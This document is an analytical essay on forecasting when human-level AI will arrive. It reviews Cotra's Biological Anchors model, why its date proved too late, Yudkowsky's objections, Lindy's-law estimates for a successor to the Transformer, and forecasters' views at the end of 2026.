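Three forecasters agreed on the late 2020s, but they were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kurzweil drew on Moravec's retina calculation. Legg came to believe from a book by Kurzweil that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*.

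Their dates have also not arrived yet, and experts still disagree about them. Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, shortened his estimate to two or three years in October 2026. But he has also said that AI needs better memory, more reliable reasoning and the ability to keep learning from experience (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Marcus expects no AGI this decade. He uses a strict definition that includes originality like Einstein's and athletic control of a body. By that standard, Legg's 2028 forecast could fail even if AI did most office work by then.

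If human-level AI arrives around 2028, Kurzweil will have been nearly right about the date, but partly for the wrong reasons. His argument required computing power to keep growing and someone to find the software, which he guessed would come from brain scans. Being wrong about the source of the software weakens his forecast less than being wrong about computing power would have, but it means he was more confident in his date in 2005 than he should have been.

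## What does this history imply for forecasting AI capabilities?

By 2020 forecasters no longer had to guess what kind of software would use the growing computing power, because GPT-3 had shown how much a Transformer could improve when made larger. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, used this to turn Moravec's comparison with the brain into a far more detailed calculation. Her report, Biological Anchors, estimates when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was about 2050, which now looks too late.

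### The Biological Anchors report

Cotra split the problem into how much training compute transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020, and how fast effective compute would grow. If growth is steady, the two combine into a simple formula:

years to wait = ln(compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

For the compute required, she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. The question has several possible answers, so she gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, summarised them in 2022:

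| What training would take | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, with feedback after up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three brain-sized networks |
| The same, with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| The same, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
| A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
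| All the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all these figures were too low. One of her biggest uncertainties was feedback, meaning how much experience the AI needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Someone answering a true-or-false question finds out in seconds how they did, while someone starting a company may need years.

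The evolution estimate multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁰ animals alive at any one time and 10⁵ operations per second per animal, roughly the rate for a nematode worm. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander found it hard to believe that anyone had calculated this, but accepted the result as an extreme upper bound.

The same review gives Cotra's cost assumptions. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better methods to halve the compute required every two to three years. If both halve every 2.5 years, each falls 256-fold by 2040, and the run then costs about $150 billion. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, reaching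 about $180 billion in 2040. A run of that size would become affordable around 2040, and the larger runs in the table would become affordable later or never.

Cotra's overall estimate was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she released the work for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

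### Why the date was too late

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought the approach had held up well and the date had not. He relied on a comparison by John Crox, who had checked the assumptions of Cotra, and of a related 2023 model by Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data. The two forecasters had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold, of which training compute contributed a factor of 3.6 and better methods a factor of 3.0. (The 3.6 for compute alone happens to equal the total they had expected.)

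Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which they had put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. The table shows how long it takes to close a gap of ten million times at different rates. The years are new calculations, and so is the middle row:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6-fold | 12.6 |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 7.6 |
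| As measured | 10.7-fold | 6.8 |

Errors in the estimate of required compute shift the forecast date less than one might expect. If transformative AI needs a thousand times more compute than a forecaster thought, it arrives 5.4 years later at the expected growth rate and 2.9 years later at the measured one. This helps explain why Alexander could say that removing all but the most plausible comparison with the brain barely changes the result, even though the evolution estimate is ten trillion times the lifetime one. An error in the growth rate, by contrast, lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

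Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a broader task that nobody could yet optimise directly. She said she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this at the time and complained that she had focused on the wrong things.

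Scale-dependence is a good explanation of what went wrong. The AlexNet study measured how little compute newer networks needed to match a fairly small one from 2012. If a method's advantage grows with the size of the training run, this measure misses most of the method's value. Alexander describes this in terms of difficulty, with measured progress varying about tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where the obvious improvements are used up.

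The measured factor of 3.0 is also uncertain. It is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from published results, but Ho now doubts that estimate. Part of the factor may also come from the Transformer becoming more valuable as budgets grow. While budgets keep growing, a forecaster can ignore whether the gains depend on that growth, because effective compute rises either way.

Davidson's model originally gave 2043 as the date for AGI, but it gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now in the middle of the debate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model in 2022. He thought algorithmic progress would be faster than she assumed, and that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges.

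### Can a new method void the calculation?

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in 2021. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI would arrive in the year computers could draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect a brain and an AI to need similar amounts of computation. Researchers had thirty years to find better methods than those of 2020, and the new methods might use computing power so differently that Cotra's estimates would not apply.

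Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. Because the Moon travels through space, he calculates when ships will be as big as the Moon. He assumes that ship lengths double every 18 years from 1858 and uses a diameter for the Moon that is ten times too small, which gives him 2052, the same year as Cotra's forecast. He chose ship size because he could measure it, and he missed the need for rockets.

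Yudkowsky also proposed a historical test. If better methods halve the compute required every two to three years, then someone using only pre-Transformer methods should be able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that an LSTM would need about 600 times as much, although this is a long extrapolation from small models. So Yudkowsky was probably right that a smooth average can be badly wrong about a particular change of method.

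The same factor of 600 looks less serious when converted into years of growth. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate developers make up the difference in about four and a half years. It is uncertain whether anyone would have kept paying for 600 times as much compute, and Gwern's doubts about that apply here too.

Yudkowsky's technical guess did worse than his general argument. He suspected that GPT's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at what people would expect of GPT-4. Models built largely on Transformers now do far more than GPT-4 could, but they don't quite test his guess, because developers have also added mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning. He had used mixtures of experts as his example of a small change that might upset the calculation, though he doubted they would succeed. They became standard, with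 a gain of somewhere between 2 and 20 times, which is useful but moves a forecast date by a year or two at most.

If AI needs a method that nobody has found, it may arrive later than the calculation suggests, as it did with Moravec's earliest forecasts. Yudkowsky had imagined opponents raise this objection, and he partly accepted it. He distinguished his claim that the calculation provides very little information about dates from his personal expectation that AI would arrive before 2050. Alexander gives him credit for the reasoning behind that expectation, which was that either deep learning would succeed early or people would have decades to find something better, and in both cases AI would arrive before the 2050s.

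On the first claim, Alexander thinks the evidence so far goes against Yudkowsky. Progress since 2020 has mostly come from more compute and measurable improvements in methods. He counts only one important change in the trend, which came with the first reasoning models in 2024, and he doesn't think it was large enough to invalidate anything.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied on LessWrong that month that this bend was exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each main GPT model before GPT-5 had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, while GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than compute, the quantity Cotra was tracking. The defender also pointed out that Yudkowsky's vague forecast of "sooner" had been more accurate than 169 pages of modelling.

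How much this matters depends on whether reasoning gave models a single boost or made them improve faster. Ho estimates that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, which is about one year of growth at the measured rate. A single gain of that size would hardly change a forecast, but a lasting increase in speed would. Going from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes seven doublings. That would take about four years at the older pace of seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at the recent pace of four months. The faster pace appeared around the time of the reasoning models, so the defender has a reasonable case, though AI's growing help with research may explain part of the speedup.

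The final date is weak evidence for either side. A prediction of "earlier than 2050" would be correct for a wide range of dates. Cotra's mistake in one growth rate does not show that the comparison with the brain was useless, or that it was sound. Several of her inputs could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### Does AI need another advance like the Transformer?

The extrapolation works only if the present kind of model can reach AGI, and some prominent researchers think it can't. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun, who trained the digit-reading network of 1989, expects the first AGIs to use deep learning but not language models, while Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun left Meta to start a company based on his view, which works on models that learn to predict how the physical world changes.

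Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's inventors and a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He argued that current models generalise far worse than people, and he guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. Sutskever contributed as much as anyone to the success of scaling, so his doubts are hard to attribute to a dislike of neural networks, but he also runs a company that is looking for an alternative to scaling.

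Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He points to the human cortex, about 100 million repeating units that start out nearly uniform and learn everything from language to running a company. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and it did not change much between apes and people. He concludes that a fairly simple learning method must exist that nobody has discovered yet. In his view, enormous amounts of compute and engineering make up for its absence in language models.

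He guesses that with the right method, one gaming graphics card could train an AI of human ability from scratch, and that getting from the first impressive results to superhuman AI might take no more than 30 person-years. He expects all this "probably" in 5 to 25 years. If he is right, trends in language models are almost no help in predicting when it will happen, and the growth of data centres is not much more help. He cites the different scaling curves of LSTMs and Transformers as a reminder that a new method has its own scaling curve.

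Byrnes, like McCarthy, holds that the machines are already fast enough and the idea is missing. This view is more plausible now than in McCarthy's day. Alexander's simple version of the lifetime estimate, 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rate Karpathy paid for computation to train nanochat, that would cost about $1.7 million, so many groups could afford to try. But the cortex shows only that some method exists, not how long people will take to find it, and neuroscientists have been looking for decades.

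Byrnes says that he is stating his belief that language models won't get there, not arguing for it in that essay. Later events have weakened one of his side arguments. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had found, despite a million-dollar prize, and he expected language models to be no more than a helpful tool, like a search engine, in finding the next method. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, as Hindustan Times reported. A theorem is a much better-defined target than a new theory of learning, but language models now contribute far more to research than a search engine does.

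The case for extrapolating AI progress can hold even if language models stop improving with scale. In Alexander's view, new methods have mattered because they let scaling continue after an older method stopped improving with more compute. As long as language models still improve with scale, companies have little reason to invest in anything else. If that improvement stops, he expects companies to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress to continue from about where it left off. The chips will already be there, so the successor won't need five years of scaling up as the Transformer did.

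The history of 2016 and 2017 gives this some support, since several groups were getting close to a replacement for the LSTM just as its limits began to matter. Carl Shulman made a similar point in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that more compute lets researchers run more experiments and makes methods that depend on compute more attractive, so some software progress follows from hardware progress.

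Vanessa Kosoy asked in the same discussion why a smooth relation between compute and performance should survive a switch to a very different method. Nobody gave a fully convincing reason. The Transformer was close to what came before it, since attention was already in use and training methods mostly stayed the same. A successor that close to the Transformer might well continue the trend, but one as different as Byrnes has in mind might do much better or worse than the trend. "A few months" also looks optimistic for learning to train a fundamentally new kind of model at scale.

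### How long might a successor take?

In the same essay, from May 2026, Alexander argues that even people who insist on a new method can't be confident that AGI is far off. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within the next t years is

P = t ÷ (t + T)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. Nine years have passed since the Transformer. For the next such advance to come within three years, at least nine-twelfths of the gap must already be over, and the chance of that is 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so for an advance of that size T is 16:

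| Years from 2026 | Chance of an advance like the Transformer | Chance of an advance like deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 20 | 69% | 56% |
| 50 | 85% | 76% |

He concludes that a sceptic should still allow a 25% chance of the needed advance within three to five years, about as long as many believers in language models expect AGI to take. The formula also gives a 10% chance that nothing like the Transformer appears for 81 years. He thinks the real wait will be shorter than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI can now help them.

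The history is too short to show whether the formula forecasts well, because it contains only two gaps between advances. Alexander's list of landmarks has the multi-layer network in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the Transformer in 2017, so the gaps are 43 and 7 years. In 1976, the formula would have given even odds of the next advance by 1985, but it came 25 years after that. In 2015, the formula would have given a 29% chance of an advance by 2017.

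An equally simple method, which assumes that advances come at a constant rate, gives a different answer. There have been two advances in the 59 years since 1967, or about one every 30 years, so the chance of another within three years is about 10%.

The result also depends heavily on which advance we count from. Counting from attention in 2014 makes T equal to 12 and lowers the three-year chance to 20%. Anyone who thinks the reasoning models of 2024 were as important as the Transformer would use a T of 2 and get 60%. The Transformer came in several steps, so its date is also partly a choice. Estimates of between 10% and 60% leave the question open, but they do support Alexander's modest conclusion that believing something is missing is a poor reason to be sure of a long wait.

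The next advance might not be enough to reach AGI. It might remove some limits of language models and leave others in place, as the Transformer did with the limits of LSTMs.

### What scale-dependence implies

If the best methods show their advantage mainly in large training runs, small experiments are a poor guide to what will replace the Transformer. A new method might be half as efficient as the current one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency might grow with the fourth root of compute, about as fast as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew in the fitted curves. A university group that tested it at 10¹⁸ FLOP would probably drop it, even though it would match the current method a little above 10¹⁹ FLOP and be five times as efficient at 10²².

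Reinforcement learning may be a method that really does depend on scale. A model that never solves a problem gets no rewards to learn from. If a large model solves one problem in ten, 1,000 attempts give about 100 successes. If a small model solves one in a million, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly give none. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks this kind of training probably depends on scale, but notes that nobody has measured it cleanly. Forethought also cites work showing the reverse, in which filtering the training text helped small models, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

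This history also suggests that methods would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. Forethought calculates that between 2017 and 2025, methods doubled in efficiency about every 7 months with the compute developers actually had. If every training run had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the doubling time would have been about 13 months, and nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the switch to the Transformer. These calculations use the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which gave larger totals than the revised version.

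So a collapse in AI investment would slow progress twice over. The table returns to the gap of ten million times, on the assumption that compute then grows only 1.4-fold a year as chips improve. The slowest rate for methods is Patel and Han's estimate for newer training recipes, which leaves out better text. These are new and rough calculations:

| Growth in compute | Growth from methods | Years to close the gap |
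|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as measured | 3.0-fold | 6.8 |
| 1.4-fold | 3.0-fold | 11 |
| 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold, doubling every 13 months | 16 |
| 1.4-fold | 1.24-fold | 29 |

Someone who treats algorithmic progress as independent of budgets would expect a crash to delay AI by about four years, but the delay could be 10 to 22 years if that progress depends on growing budgets. A legal limit on the size of training runs would also delay AI for longer than most estimates of algorithmic progress suggest.

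Larger computers should also make new methods easier to find, because in a large enough experiment a good idea outperforms existing methods even when it is badly implemented. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a terrible version of it would then beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 instead of 1,000, so researchers could hardly miss it. With more compute, they need less skill at guessing which ideas deserve a careful trial. Forethought therefore doubts plans to keep expanding compute while holding back progress in methods.

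Past progress at a fixed level of compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that progress will slow if compute stops growing. But if each new level of compute makes new methods worth using, the record at lower levels is a weak guide to how many useful methods remain to be found at the next level. The evidence could lengthen or shorten a forecast, depending on which of these considerations matters more, and nobody knows that yet.

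### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades. In February, Alexander described a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates mostly from people who expect the present approach to fail. The forecasts below are for different achievements, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. Sutskever's and Byrnes's forecasts and Crox's calculation all date from 2025.

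| Forecaster | Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| thezvi | Fully self-improving AI less than a year away, on a simple extrapolation | Choosing research directions is as easy to automate as writing code |
| Legg | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | A modest target: the mental tasks most people typically do |
| Hassabis | AGI in two to three years | Researchers soon solve memory, reliable reasoning and continual learning |
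| Davidson's model, updated by Crox | AGI in 2030 | Budgets and methods keep growing at recent rates, and enough effective compute is sufficient |
| Marcus | No AGI this decade | A strict definition, and a need for more than language models |
| Sutskever | 5 to 20 years for a system that learns like a person | Scaling alone won't fix poor generalisation |
| Byrnes | Probably 5 to 25 years | Someone has to discover a different learning method |

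Hassabis and Sutskever disagree less than their forecast dates suggest. Both think something is missing, but they differ on how hard it will be to find.

Evidence on some of these assumptions should arrive soon. If AI agents begin to choose research directions as well as people do at their best, the case for a missing method weakens, regardless of who is right about the cortex. If they keep getting better at well-specified tasks but stay poor at choosing what to work on, the earliest forecasts will fail first, probably within two years. A fall in investment would make the early dates much less likely, but it would not show that anyone was wrong about the methods. Almost none of these outcomes would rule out Byrnes's range before 2050, because the idea he thinks is missing could be found in any year, and trends in compute would give little warning of it.
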